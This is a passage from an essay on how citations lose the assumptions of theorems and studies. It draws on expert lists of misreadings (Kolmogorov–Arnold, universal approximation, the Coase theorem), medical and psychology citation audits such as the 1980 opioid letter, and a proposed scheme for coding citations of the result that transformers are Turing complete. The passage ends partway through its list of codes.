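| | Residual connections | Unknown | Open |

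## Misread theorems and results collected by experts

Some of the best evidence on how citations drop a theorem's assumptions comes from specialists who kept seeing other authors misstate a result they knew well and wrote down examples. Shen and colleagues did something close to this for claims about in-context learning. Ismailov, a mathematician, did it for two older theorems about what neural networks can represent. Those two aren't quite equivalence theorems, because they compare networks with functions instead of with another system, but citations can drop their conditions in the same way.

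### True claims credited to the wrong theorem

The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem concerns functions of several variables. Multiplication is an easy example, because

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2,$$

which uses only sums, differences and functions of one variable. The theorem extends this to every continuous function on the unit cube (all points whose *n* coordinates lie between 0 and 1, with those end values included):

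$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big).$$

The inner functions $\varphi_{q,p}$ and outer functions $\Phi_q$ are all continuous, but only the outer ones depend on *f*. With two variables, there are ten inner functions and five outer ones.

Continuity is the condition that citations most obviously omit. The 2024 paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a design inspired by the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, states that "in a sense" the theorem showed that "the only true multivariate function is addition". Ismailov lists six more papers that omit continuity. One of them, a follow-up with some of the same authors, extends the claim to multivariate operations in general, which would include division, though division isn't continuous at zero.

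Sums and compositions of continuous functions are continuous, so the formula above can't produce a function with a jump. But Ismailov proved in 2023 that a similar formula holds for all functions, including discontinuous ones, if the outer functions may be discontinuous too. The claim about "any multivariate function" is therefore true, but the theorem cited for it is the wrong one. The claim also doesn't extend to networks built from continuous one-variable functions, which can't represent a jump exactly.

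Five other papers keep the continuity condition but state the theorem for any bounded domain, whereas the original proof also requires the domain to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. One can always extend a continuous function on a closed and bounded set to a surrounding cube and apply the theorem there. A continuous function on an open set may have no such extension. For example, $1/(x_1x_2)$ is continuous inside the unit square but grows without limit towards two of the edges, so it has no continuous extension to the closed square.

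Ismailov nevertheless calls the five papers' statement valid, citing his later theorem. This looks too generous. In the version he quotes, the outer functions are *continuous*, so the right-hand side of the formula would stay bounded on the square, while $1/(x_1x_2)$ does not. The corollary he cites leaves out the continuity of the outer functions. If a specialist can lose one condition while restoring another, a second specialist should probably check any assumption list before coders rely on it.

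### How many neurons?

Ismailov also discusses the universal approximation theorem. By this theorem, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as one likes, provided that the activation function (the one-variable function that each neuron applies) is continuous and not a polynomial. Authors usually add "given enough hidden neurons". Ismailov objects that hundreds of papers treat the need for more neurons as unavoidable, when it depends on the number of inputs, the number of layers and the activation function.

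With one hidden layer and two or more inputs, the growth is unavoidable, because no fixed number of neurons can approximate every continuous function. With a single input, one neuron is enough for some specially constructed activation functions. One such function is built from a list of all polynomials with rational coefficients, which can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired. The number line is divided into segments, and the activation function follows a different polynomial from the list on every other segment, with smooth joins in between. To approximate a given function, one sets the neuron's threshold so that it shifts the input onto the segment with a suitable polynomial. The network doesn't need to grow, because changing the threshold is enough to select any polynomial in the infinite list.

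For any number of inputs *d*, a network with two hidden layers can reach any accuracy with a fixed number of neurons. Ismailov puts this number at 3*d* + 2, or 32 neurons for ten inputs. The formula he prints seems to need more, because it has a separate first-layer threshold for each pair of neurons across the two layers. By the usual way of counting, that would make 242 neurons for ten inputs, though this number doesn't depend on the accuracy either.

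These examples are weaker than the ones about continuity. Ismailov quotes the textbook *Deep Learning*, in which Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write that a large enough network exists for any desired accuracy and that the theorem doesn't give its size. Both statements are true, and they are good advice for the activation functions that people use. The common ReLU function, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the graph of a ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of straight pieces and can't closely match a sufficiently wiggly target. The textbook omits "for ordinary activation functions", but this does readers little harm. Citing Ismailov's own result as "32 neurons can approximate any function of ten variables" would mislead an engineer much more.

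Coders shouldn't treat an expert's list of misreadings as a list of confirmed errors. Ismailov faults twelve papers over the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, but he quotes a sentence or so from five and lists the other seven only by reference. If "continuous" appears a sentence earlier in any of them, a coder who read the whole citation context would count that paper as keeping the continuity assumption.

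### When the lost condition makes a system look worse

An author who drops a condition such as "continuous" makes a theorem look stronger than it is. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) collected cases from research on language technology in which a lost condition made systems look weaker than they were. His cases are mostly about experiments, and the models in them are long out of date.

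One misread result comes from a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who used an algorithm to alter the examples in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, in ways that fool models but not people. The best model they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 and 50 on two altered sets. A year later, researchers began to pretrain models on large amounts of text before teaching them a task. XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019, scored 89 on the original questions and 69 and 77 on the altered sets, where its error rate was about half that of the earlier model. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems" without mentioning that the experiment predated pretraining, and Bowman found similar statements with the same omission in other highly cited work.

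Bowman concludes that there was no reason to expect the old failures to resemble those of newer models in size or kind. His own figures don't fully support this. XLNet still lost 20 points on one altered set and 12 on the other, compared with 42 and 31 for the 2017 model. A claim that omitted the date would therefore still be right that current models do worse on altered questions, but wrong about how much worse.

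One of Bowman's examples is a test set by Nie and colleagues, who had people write questions while interacting with a model and kept those the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly (an invented figure). It would score zero on a test set made of the other five, and so would a careful human on a set made of their own mistakes. A low score on such a set is therefore almost no evidence of ability in absolute terms. Bowman found papers that cited the results without mentioning this design, including one that concluded that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences".

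Bowman's remaining citation case is the closest to a theorem. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, and Bowman accepts this for some definitions of "meaning", such as a relation between words and the world outside language. Under that definition, the argument doesn't imply anything about how well a model translates or answers questions, but one citing paper used it to support a claim about models' performance on language tasks. Another reported it accurately but then used it to justify a new regularization technique (a way of constraining training), although the model would still be learning from form alone. Because the second paper's mistake is in how it applies the argument, a coder who read only the citing sentence would record no loss.

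Citations of equivalence theorems can contain the same kind of understatement. "Transformers can't go beyond constant-depth circuits" makes a language model look weaker than it is if the citation omits that the theorem covers only models that take no intermediate steps. A coder who looks only for exaggeration would miss this.

Bowman also suggests that understatements last because researchers try to repeat each success on the next generation of models but have little reason to repeat a failure, so an old failure can continue to represent the whole field. He proposes, without testing the rule, that anyone who cites a failure should state which kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

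### A count from economics

Economists have counted misreadings of the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a careful version of the theorem, in which rational people who can bargain at no cost will put resources to efficient use regardless of who initially holds the legal rights.

Suppose a factory's smoke costs a laundry 100 a year and a filter costs 60 (invented figures). If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry pays for the filter, because 60 is less than 100. But if bargaining costs 50, the laundry would have to spend 110 to avoid a loss of 100, so a factory with the right to pollute keeps polluting, and the outcome depends on who has the right.

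In his 1960 article, Ronald Coase described a world of costless bargaining as a useful fiction and devoted about two-thirds of the text to other matters, chiefly the costs of coordination in the real world. George Stigler turned the fiction into a named theorem in his 1966 textbook. Yalcintas (2010), in *The ‘Coase Theorem’ vs. Coase Theorem Proper*, asked how many later articles mistook Stigler's theorem for Coase's message. He drew up four lists of ten articles that mention the theorem: the most cited, the most cited after 1991, the earliest and the most recent. He coded 32 of the 40 entries as misrepresenting Coase, 4 as correct and 4 as not applicable. He also cites an earlier survey of 45 textbooks, which found that 80 percent misrepresented Coase's main argument.

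These figures measure whom articles credit with the theorem, not whether they state its assumptions. Yalcintas quotes from twelve of the articles, and all twelve excerpts keep the condition on bargaining costs in some form. Eight describe transaction costs as absent or negligible, three use words such as "obstacles" or "frictions", and one requires only that the costs be "low". His table counts eleven of the twelve as misrepresentations, but if error meant dropping this condition, the rate for the same excerpts could be 0%.

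Coding these excerpts one assumption at a time would give more mixed results. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler keep the condition on transaction costs, but they also claim that the *final* allocation will be the same whoever starts with the right. Medema's version allows that stronger conclusion only under further conditions that the excerpt doesn't mention, roughly that people's wealth doesn't affect what they will pay.

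The excerpt that requires "low" costs belongs in a separate category because it weakens the assumption rather than omitting it. According to the *Appendix* to Medema's article, versions that allow small but positive costs are especially common in textbooks. In the example above, a bargaining cost of 10 would not prevent the deal, since the laundry would pay 70 to save 100. But one of the articles Yalcintas quotes finds that arbitrarily small costs can lead to permanent disagreement if the bargainers prefer simpler strategies. Writing "wide" where a kernel theorem has "infinitely wide" weakens an assumption in the same way, and a yes-or-no code for each assumption would hide the change.

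Yalcintas's figures have problems even as a measure of misattribution. Seven articles appear on two lists, so the 40 entries cover only 33 articles. He gives the share as about 75 percent, but 32 of 40 is 80 percent. He also describes an article by Halpin as sticking to the erroneous reading in the text but codes it as correct in the table. A second coder might have caught this, but he reports none.

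Medema found dozens of statements of the Coase theorem, many inconsistent with each other, and no generally accepted formal proof. There is therefore no agreed list of assumptions to check citations against. This is less of a problem in machine learning, where the theorems on linear attention and infinite width each have a published proof to start from.

### Why chosen examples give no rate

Nie and colleagues kept only questions that the model got wrong, so their test set can't show how often a model is right. Collections of misreadings have the same defect. Ismailov names twelve papers that misstate the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, but his note doesn't show how common the error is, because he had no reason to list the papers that got it right. Twelve papers would be 24% of the total if 50 had reported the theorem, but 0.4% if 3,000 had (both totals are hypothetical).

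Such a collection also cannot establish a trend. Ismailov writes that the misconceptions have become "increasingly prevalent", and most of the misstatements he cites date from 2024 and 2025. But Kolmogorov–Arnold networks were introduced in 2024 and led to many new papers that mention the theorem. The number of misreadings would have risen even if the share of authors who misread it had stayed the same or fallen. Some of the twelve papers may also have copied the mistake from one another, in which case they represent fewer than twelve separate mistakes.

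The collections prove that particular losses happen in published work. Authors drop a condition that sounds technical ("continuous"), forget the date of an experiment, or report a result correctly and then use it for something it doesn't support. Anyone drawing up an assumption list can use these errors as a guide to what to look for.

Estimating an error rate requires a sample drawn before anyone knows which items are wrong. In a study of a different question, Bowman randomly sampled ten conference papers that analysed pretrained language models and found that five had studied only BERT, which was then nearly three years old. Because the sample was random, half is a fair estimate of the share among all such papers at that conference, but with only ten papers the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. An audit of citations also needs a random sample, with many more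 than ten items.

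## Citation audits coded by hand

Citation audits in medicine and psychology start from a sample of citations, which collections of misreadings lack. Researchers look up each source and record whether the citing text represents it fairly. None of these audits concerns theorems, but one counts how often a single qualifier is omitted across all the citations of one text. An audit of an equivalence theorem would have to do the same for each assumption.

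### A letter about hospital patients

In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients without such a history, despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", omits two qualifiers on this result, the hospital setting and the absence of earlier addiction.

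Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, searched for every citation of the letter up to March 2017. They found 608, while 11 other letters from the same few issues of the journal had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter. Of the 608 articles, 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital, and 439 (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who are given opioids seldom become addicted.

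This omission matters because hospital patients mostly take opioids briefly and under supervision, while people with chronic pain may take them at home for years. Four cases among hospital patients are very weak evidence about long-term use at home. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. Their count can't test this, because it records what authors wrote, not what doctors read or prescribed.

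The retention rate for "in hospital" is better measured against the 439 articles that used the letter as evidence than against all 608 that cited it, because some of the 608 cited it for other purposes. Of the 608, 117 (19%) mentioned the hospital. Even if all 117 were among the 439, the other 322 (73%) left it out. The Washington Times (2017) missed the distinction between the two groups when it reported that 491 articles "did not accurately cite the letter".

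Leung and colleagues also note that citations endorsing the letter have become much less common in recent years. Critics have a reason to mention the hospital setting, because their main objection to how others have used the letter is based on it. The overall retention rate could therefore rise even if those who rely on the letter become no more careful. The same could happen to a theorem after a prominent critique, such as the one by Shen and colleagues on gradient descent, so an audit should track supporters and critics separately.

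CBS News quoted one citing sentence, which said that a "pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction". The sentence kept the qualifier about the patients' history, but it omitted that the patients were in hospital and described addiction as impossible rather than rare. Counting the citations that omit the hospital setting captures only the first of these errors.

### Three grades of accuracy

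Most audits sample many articles and give each citation a single overall grade. *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,347 claims from 89 articles in eight leading psychology journals with the studies cited for them. Each claim was coded 0 if it was accurate (81.2% of claims), 1 if it was partly accurate but left out important nuance (9.3%), and 2 if it mischaracterized the finding (9.5%). Neither the number of authors nor the seniority of the first author made a difference to accuracy.

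The middle grade comes closest to qualifier loss, but it is broader. In the worked examples that accompany their study, *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, Cobb and colleagues give a 1 to a claim about support between people in general that cites a study of romantic couples. They also give a 1 for the opposite fault, citing a study of Asians as a whole for a claim about Chinese people. Other claims get a 1 because they join a supported statement to an unsupported one, or contain a small error. So the 9.3% includes many cases of qualifier loss, but it also includes other faults.

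An overall grade can also hide an omission. In another example, a paper stated that joint replacement is a risk factor for developing chronic opioid use. The cited study covered only knee replacement. Six months after surgery, more than a third of the patients who had taken opioids beforehand were taking them, compared with only a small fraction of those who had not. Cobb and colleagues coded the claim 1 because it left out the patients' earlier opioid use. They don't mention that the claim also extends a result about knees to joints in general. A coder working through a list of conditions would have recorded both omissions.

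Choosing between a 1 and a 2 also takes judgement. Cobb and colleagues gave a 2 to the claim that people who feel connected to their community have less depression and anxiety, because they judged that the cited study contradicts it. But the passage they quote reports no effect in an analysis that already adjusts for support from family and friends. If connectedness was related to depression before that adjustment, the claim is true but missing a qualifier, and a 1 would be fairer.

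In *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues applied the three grades to a 2025 United States government report about children's health. They coded all 154 of its citations to peer-reviewed empirical studies and judged 75 (48.7%) accurate, 48 (31.2%) partially accurate and 31 (20.1%) inaccurate. Since they coded every such citation, the uncertainty in these figures comes from the grading and not from sampling.

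Two of the four authors graded each citation separately and then discussed any disagreement. If they still disagreed, they chose the milder grade. Before discussion, their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.69 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.78), a measure that treats a gap of two grades as worse than a gap of one. By the usual convention this is "substantial" agreement, though the two graders still differed on a fair number of citations.

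The same group had earlier audited 16 briefs that the American Psychological Association (APA) had submitted to the US Supreme Court and other courts. They graded 20.3% of the citations as partially accurate and 6.9% as inaccurate. Compared with the psychology journals, the briefs had a smaller share of inaccurate citations but more than twice the share of partially accurate ones. This could be because the briefs' writers compressed findings for judges, or because the coders were stricter about nuance than Cobb and colleagues were. A high kappa within one team doesn't rule out the second explanation, because two coders can agree with each other and both be stricter than another team. Comparing the briefs with the MAHA report is safer because the teams overlapped.

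### Forty years of audits in medicine

Medical researchers have checked citations by hand since the 1980s. They call this "quotation accuracy", although most of the "quotations" are paraphrases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 audits covering 32,074 quotations or references, and estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of the errors were major, meaning that the source doesn't support the claim at all. The error rate did not change detectably for quotations published between 1984 and 2022, and did not improve in the last ten years.

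Error rates varied widely around the average. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new audit of the same kind could plausibly report a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found slightly fewer errors in journals with higher impact factors, but this explained only a small part of the variation.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%, from 28 audits. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated that estimate from the same audits with their new method, it fell to 17.0%. Almost all of the difference between 25.4% and the newer estimate of 16.9% therefore comes from the change in method, so it isn't evidence that doctors became much more careful.

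The new method divided the number of errors by the number of citations instead of the number of references. Authors often cite a reference more than once, 1.56 times on average in the audits that reported this. If a paper has 100 references, cites them 156 times and gets 20 of those citations wrong (the 20 is invented), its error rate is 20% per reference but about 13% per citation. Many audits counted errors in all the citations but divided by the number of references, so for 22 audits Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of citations themselves.

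Baethge and Jergas, who call their approach conservative, may have overcorrected the error rates of 22 audits. The adjusted rates average 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24 audits. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the adjustment gives about 20%, so the adjustment could account for most of the gap. If some of the 22 audits checked only one citation per reference, they needed no adjustment, and the overall rate of 16.9% is too low.

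Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5% from 15 studies. He also tried to remove "secondary" citations, which cite a review for a result that the review took from another source, though such citations may describe the result correctly. Baethge and Jergas kept them in the total and estimated their share at 5.3%.

Neither estimate measures how often citations drop qualifiers. In Mogull's scheme, an overgeneralization is a *minor* error if it doesn't significantly change the original assertion. His example is a paper that claimed blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) were not associated with later cancer. The cited study had found no association with *breast* cancer. That seems a strange error to call minor, since it would badly mislead a reader interested in lung cancer. The same category includes slips such as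 "42 patients" for a study of 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Baethge and Jergas put minor errors at 7.8% of quotations, but that figure doesn't separate lost qualifiers from slips.

### Why the rates differ

The highest overall miscitation rate in a large review of journal articles, 44.8%, comes from management and applied psychology, where Simmering and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 1,400 papers for *Cognitive biases and research miscitations*. Their keywords include "common method variance", a distortion that can arise when researchers measure two things with the same instrument, such as one questionnaire. This suggests they looked at citations on that one methodological topic. If so, the figure applies to a technical subject that many authors cite to justify a procedure but few study in depth, and it shouldn't be generalized to psychology as a whole.

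Equivalence theorems may be cited in much the same way, so the explanation from Simmering and colleagues may apply to them too. They argue that even authors who want to cite correctly can make mistakes because of how memory works. People may confuse one source with another, come to believe a claim because they have seen it repeated, or remember the gist of a paper without its details. Remembering only the gist would lead directly to qualifier loss. For example, someone might remember "Transformers are RNNs" from the paper by Katharopoulos and colleagues but forget the feature map and the causal mask. Simmering and colleagues report only "some support" for these explanations, and we can't tell from a finished citation what its author remembered.

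The audits also differ in what they count and in where a lost qualifier ends up:

| Audit | Sample | Unit | Rate | How the audit treats a lost qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid letter | All citations found of one letter | Citing article | 80.8% omit the hospital | Counts it directly |
| Psychology journals | 89 articles | Claim | 18.8% below full accuracy | Usually "partially accurate", along with other faults |
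| Court briefs | 16 briefs | Citation | 27.2% below full accuracy | Same |
| MAHA report | One report | Citation | 51.3% below full accuracy | Same |
| Medical journals | 46 earlier audits | Quotation, partly estimated | 16.9% wrong | Often "minor", along with slips |

The definition of a citation error can roughly double the reported rate. An audit of psychology journals would report 9.5% if it counted only claims that the source fails to support, but 18.8% if it also counted missing nuance. The College Fix, in *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*, reports that Cumberledge and two co-authors checked five top history journals and found that 24.27% of citations do not substantiate the claim they accompany. That standard is closer to the narrower one in psychology, so the history rate should probably be compared with 9.5% rather than 18.8%, although citation conventions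 in history also make sources harder to check.

Some coding schemes have no obvious category for a citation that omits a condition. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature*, an audit of 50 texts that cite one paper on folic acid, sorts errors into selective citation, citation bias, secondary citation, opposite findings and facts not found in the source. A coder who noticed a missing condition would have to put it in an ill-fitting category or leave it uncoded.

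The choice of sample matters at least as much. Leung and colleagues studied the 1980 letter because of its role in arguments about opioids, and its citation count was already extraordinary. Baethge and Jergas excluded audits of single papers from their meta-analysis because people tend to audit a paper when they already suspect that others misquote it. The 80.8% is the rate for that letter, and there is no reason to expect another letter to have the same rate.

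### Are most lost qualifiers harmless?

The audit of court briefs drew three published commentaries. The supportive one, *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025), says that the partially accurate citations, a fifth of the total, "omitted key qualifiers". The other two in effect dispute that the omitted qualifiers were important.

In *Citation accuracy, misinformation, and harmless error in American Psychological Association amicus curiae briefs* (2025), Dvoskin, Krauss and DeMatteo accept that the APA should correct inaccurate citations but argue that most are "likely harmless errors", a legal term for mistakes that did not affect the outcome of a case. They also object to how Marcus and colleagues coded the briefs, and say the audit rests on a misunderstanding of how courts use them. *The translation of psychological science for the public good* (2025) adds that Marcus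 and colleagues applied a scheme designed for scientific papers to briefs without modifying it, which inflated the share of partially accurate citations.

The objection about coding has some force. A judge doesn't need every detail of a study's sample, and a brief that included them all would be unreadable. The figures fit this account, since briefs exceed journals only in citations graded partially accurate. Similarly, an author who mentions a theorem in an introduction may not need to state every assumption. But the objection shows only that some omissions may be acceptable, not how many.

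The claim about outcomes is harder to assess. *When Amicus Curiae Briefs Are Inimicus Curiae Briefs* (2023), a law review article, reports compelling evidence that amicus briefs strongly influence judges. The Dispatch's *With Amici Like These …* describes a miscitation that reached a Supreme Court opinion. An association of medical colleges had mischaracterized a study of newborn deaths in its brief, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson repeated the resulting false statistic. However, the brief did not come from the APA, the statistic was false rather than incomplete, and Jackson was writing in dissent, so the error didn't change the ruling. The case is evidence that judges may fail to catch a miscitation, but it is little evidence of how often a missing qualifier matters.

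In an earlier study cited by Baethge and Jergas, Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the message of the citing paper, 74% as of intermediate importance and 5% as negligible. These ratings don't show how serious the errors were, because a quotation can be central to a paper while the error in it is small. For example, if an author's whole argument depends on a trial and he misreports its size by two patients, the quotation is important but the error is harmless. Baethge and Jergas concede that there is little firm evidence on the consequences of quotation errors.

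A more direct test is to restore the missing words and ask whether a reader would still draw the citing author's conclusion. With "in hospital" restored, a doctor about to prescribe opioids for years of back pain would no longer find the 1980 letter reassuring. The same omission would do no harm in an article about pain relief on hospital wards. As with a theorem, the harm depends on how the citing author uses the result.

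The MAHA report provides two harder cases. In one, the report argued that a food safety system burdens small producers, and cited a study without mentioning that it concerned the Romanian meat industry. Restoring "Romanian" doesn't make the claim false, because American producers may well face the same burden, but it removes most of the support the citation seemed to provide. An omission can therefore leave a reader with a true belief and poor grounds for it. The harmless-error defence would excuse this because it is based only on the outcome, but the purpose of a citation is to supply grounds.

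In the second case, the report stated that ear tubes for children with repeated infections "did not reduce infections in trials" and presented this as evidence of surgery without benefit. The trial it cited had compared tubes with antibiotics. Marcus and colleagues suggest that omitting the comparison might not have been serious if the report hadn't argued against antibiotics elsewhere. That seems too lenient, because a treatment that does no better than antibiotics may still do much better than nothing, and a parent who read only that sentence would reasonably conclude that tubes are useless. Marcus and colleagues are right, though, that the argument against antibiotics makes the omission worse, because a reader who accepted both passages would reject both treatments.

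Most of the omissions in the court briefs could be harmless, but none of these studies asked readers what they concluded from a citation with and without its qualifier. Even if most omissions are harmless, the total harm could still be large. Most of the letters that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed around January 1980 were cited only a handful of times, and misquoting them probably hurt nobody. If Leung and colleagues are even partly right about the opioid crisis, one widely repeated omission did more harm than all of those misquotations combined.

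### What carries over to theorems

Omitted qualifiers are easier to identify in citations of equivalence theorems than in the citations these audits covered, because a theorem's assumptions are mostly explicit. In an empirical study, almost any feature could be a qualifier, such as the country, the joint or the comparison treatment, and the coder has to notice which ones the citing author left out. With a list of a theorem's assumptions, a trained coder can check whether the citing text mentions, for example, a causal mask, without having to decide what might matter.

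Cobb and colleagues counted it as an error to apply a general finding to a particular group, because an average over many Asian populations may not hold for one of them. This kind of error also largely disappears with theorems, because a statement proved for every member of a class holds for each one. For example, an author can correctly cite the linear attention theorem for a particular feature map that meets its conditions.

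Judging whether an omission matters is harder for theorems than for empirical studies. Most readers can see why a study of Romanian meat producers is weak evidence about American ones. Far fewer can see that a kernel theorem's conclusion can fail if the network divides by the width instead of its square root, while the smoothness of the activation function hardly matters. Because both assumptions look like technical details, a coder who doesn't know the mathematics would probably grade their omission alike and, under a scheme like Mogull's, might call both omissions minor.

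Coders are likely to agree less at the same point. The seven medical audits that reported kappa averaged 0.73, close to the 0.69 for the MAHA report, but Baethge and Jergas caution that coders may agree better on major errors than on minor ones. Lost qualifiers are often minor errors. Two coders should agree more easily on whether the word "linear" appears than on whether its absence misleads anyone. An audit that combined both questions in one grade would therefore lose most of the advantage of having a list.

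The choice of theorem needs the same caution as the choice of letter. To learn how often citations of equivalence theorems in general drop qualifiers, an auditor would have to choose several theorems by a rule fixed in advance, such as citation count, and include some that nobody has complained about.

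## How to code citing sentences for retained assumptions

An audit of one equivalence theorem can take most of its methods from earlier work. Leung and colleagues showed how to collect every citation of a single text, Marcus and colleagues had two people grade each citation before discussing it, and computational linguists have studied how much of the text around a citation relates to the cited work. The combination is untested, and a team that used it would probably change some of the rules after a pilot.

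The example throughout is Pérez and colleagues' proof that transformers are Turing complete. Four entries from its assumption list are enough to show how the coding works: arbitrary precision, hard attention, unlimited intermediate steps and position codes.

### Choosing the citations

The auditor starts with a list of every paper that cites the theorem on a fixed date. Pérez and colleagues published the theorem in 2019 and again in 2021 under another title, so the auditor must search for citations of both versions and merge the results. Many citing papers also exist as both a preprint and a published article. The list should keep only one of the two, chosen by the same rule for every paper.

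A citation search will miss sentences that state a theorem without citing it. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) begin the abstract of *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* by saying that hard-attention transformers with intermediate steps "are known to be Turing-complete". They give no reference there, since abstracts rarely contain any. Such sentences probably become more common as a theorem becomes common knowledge.

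The auditor then groups the listed papers by year and type (survey or research paper) and draws a random sample from each group. A single sample from the whole list could easily contain too few surveys for a useful comparison.

If the auditor samples some groups more heavily than others, the results need weights. As an invented example, suppose the list has 300 research papers and 60 surveys, and the auditor takes 60 of each. Each contains one reporting citation, and 18 of the sampled research papers and 6 of the surveys state a given assumption. The raw rate is 24 out of 120, or 20%. But each sampled research paper represents five papers on the list and each survey represents only itself, so the estimate for the whole list is (5 × 18 + 6)/360, or about 27%.

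The auditor needs the full text of every sampled paper. Jiang and Chen (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Contextualised Segment-Wise Citation Function Classification* after merging and relabelling six collections of citations, because the words that explained a citation were sometimes far from it. Papers the auditor can't obtain should stay in the count as missing, because replacing them with papers that are free online could bias the sample.

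Two people then screen out citations that don't report the theorem. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* cites Pérez and colleagues as part of a line of research on "the algorithmic power of transformers". This describes the topic of the research without stating a result, so it has no assumptions to lose. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), a paper on the computational power of prompting, is less clear-cut. It lists thirteen papers, two of them by Pérez and colleagues, as studies of transformers "under realistic abstractions". That sentence doesn't report a result either, but the next one uses Pérez and colleagues as an example, so the screeners need to read on before deciding.

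### How far to read

*Big Bird* (2020), a paper about a transformer for long texts, reports that Pérez and colleagues showed the full transformer to be Turing complete. That sentence contains none of the four assumptions, but in the next sentence *Big Bird* adds that the result relies on arbitrary precision, which it calls "unrealistic". A coder who read only the first sentence would wrongly record this assumption as lost.

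Two hand-annotated collections seem to differ widely in how common such cases are. In the test set of Lauscher and colleagues' collection, 2,795 of 3,313 citation contexts (84%) were a single sentence. *FINECITE* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2025) marked 1,056 contexts in computational linguistics papers and found that a one-sentence window matched only 30.4% of them.

Most of this difference probably comes from the definitions. Lauscher and colleagues had annotators select whole sentences. Jantsch and colleagues let them mark parts of sentences, so a context of half a sentence and a context of three sentences both fail to match a one-sentence window. The 70% of contexts outside the 30.4% can therefore include some that are shorter than a sentence, as well as some that run past its end. The average context was about 45 words, which is one long sentence or two short ones.

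Jantsch and colleagues also define a context by its meaning. It can contain information taken from the cited work, the citing author's use or opinion of that work, and background that explains why the author cites it. Qualifiers should mostly appear in the information, which made up 27% of the marked words. Annotators also agreed best on this part, with an overlap score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for use or opinion and 0.34 for background. But the remark about precision in *Big Bird* is both information and opinion about the theorem, so coders can't read only for information.

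Letting each coder decide where the context ends would be a mistake, because people don't agree well on that. When Lauscher and colleagues gave annotators the purpose of a citation and asked them to pick out the sentences that expressed it, the overlap between their selections and the reference answer was only about 0.64. In an audit, a disagreement about where to stop reading would then look like a disagreement about whether an assumption is present.

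Giving both coders the same passage is safer. Jiang and Chen used two sentences before the citing sentence and three after it, which they found covered most cases. The auditor should add every other sentence in the paper that refers to the theorem, including those that use phrases such as "this result" or "their construction". Searching for the authors' names will miss some of these. Lauscher and colleagues highlighted the citation markers automatically but told annotators to treat the highlighting as a rough guide and look for other mentions themselves.

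Reading a longer passage can make coding less accurate. Lauscher and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the purpose of a citation. It found at least one correct purpose for 74% of test contexts when given only the citing sentence, 78% when given the context that people had marked, and 53% when given nine sentences. Extra text misleads people less than it misleads this classifier, but they may still credit the theorem with a condition that belongs to another paper. A condition should count only if the text attaches it to the cited theorem.

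As an exception, coders should count a convention that applies to the whole citing paper. For example, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* assumes unlimited precision unless it says otherwise. That convention determines what "transformer" means in the rest of the paper, including in sentences that cite other people's theorems.

Corrections can also appear far from the citation. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who claims transformers are Turing complete should state the assumptions. Their first paragraph lists sixteen works as making the claim, but in a note to a table several pages later, they say that at least two don't explicitly make it. Someone who reads only the introduction would get the wrong impression of those two, although the paper as a whole is accurate.

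For each assumption, coders should record whether it appears in the citing sentence, in the fixed passage, or only elsewhere in the paper. This gives three retention rates. The rate for the fixed passage is the best main result, since that passage is close to what someone who looks up the citation would read.

Coders should also code each citation separately when a sentence cites several works. Jiang and Chen give an example of a sentence that cites one work to point out a weakness and another only to acknowledge it. Authors often cite several theorems together, and a qualifier that fits one may not fit the others.

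### The codes

Each assumption gets one of five codes:

- *Stated*: the text names the assumption clearly enough for a reader to check it against a particular model, for example "with arbitrary precision".
- *Vaguely signalled*: the text says that there are conditions but not what they are ("under certain conditions"), or gives a weaker version, such as "high precision".
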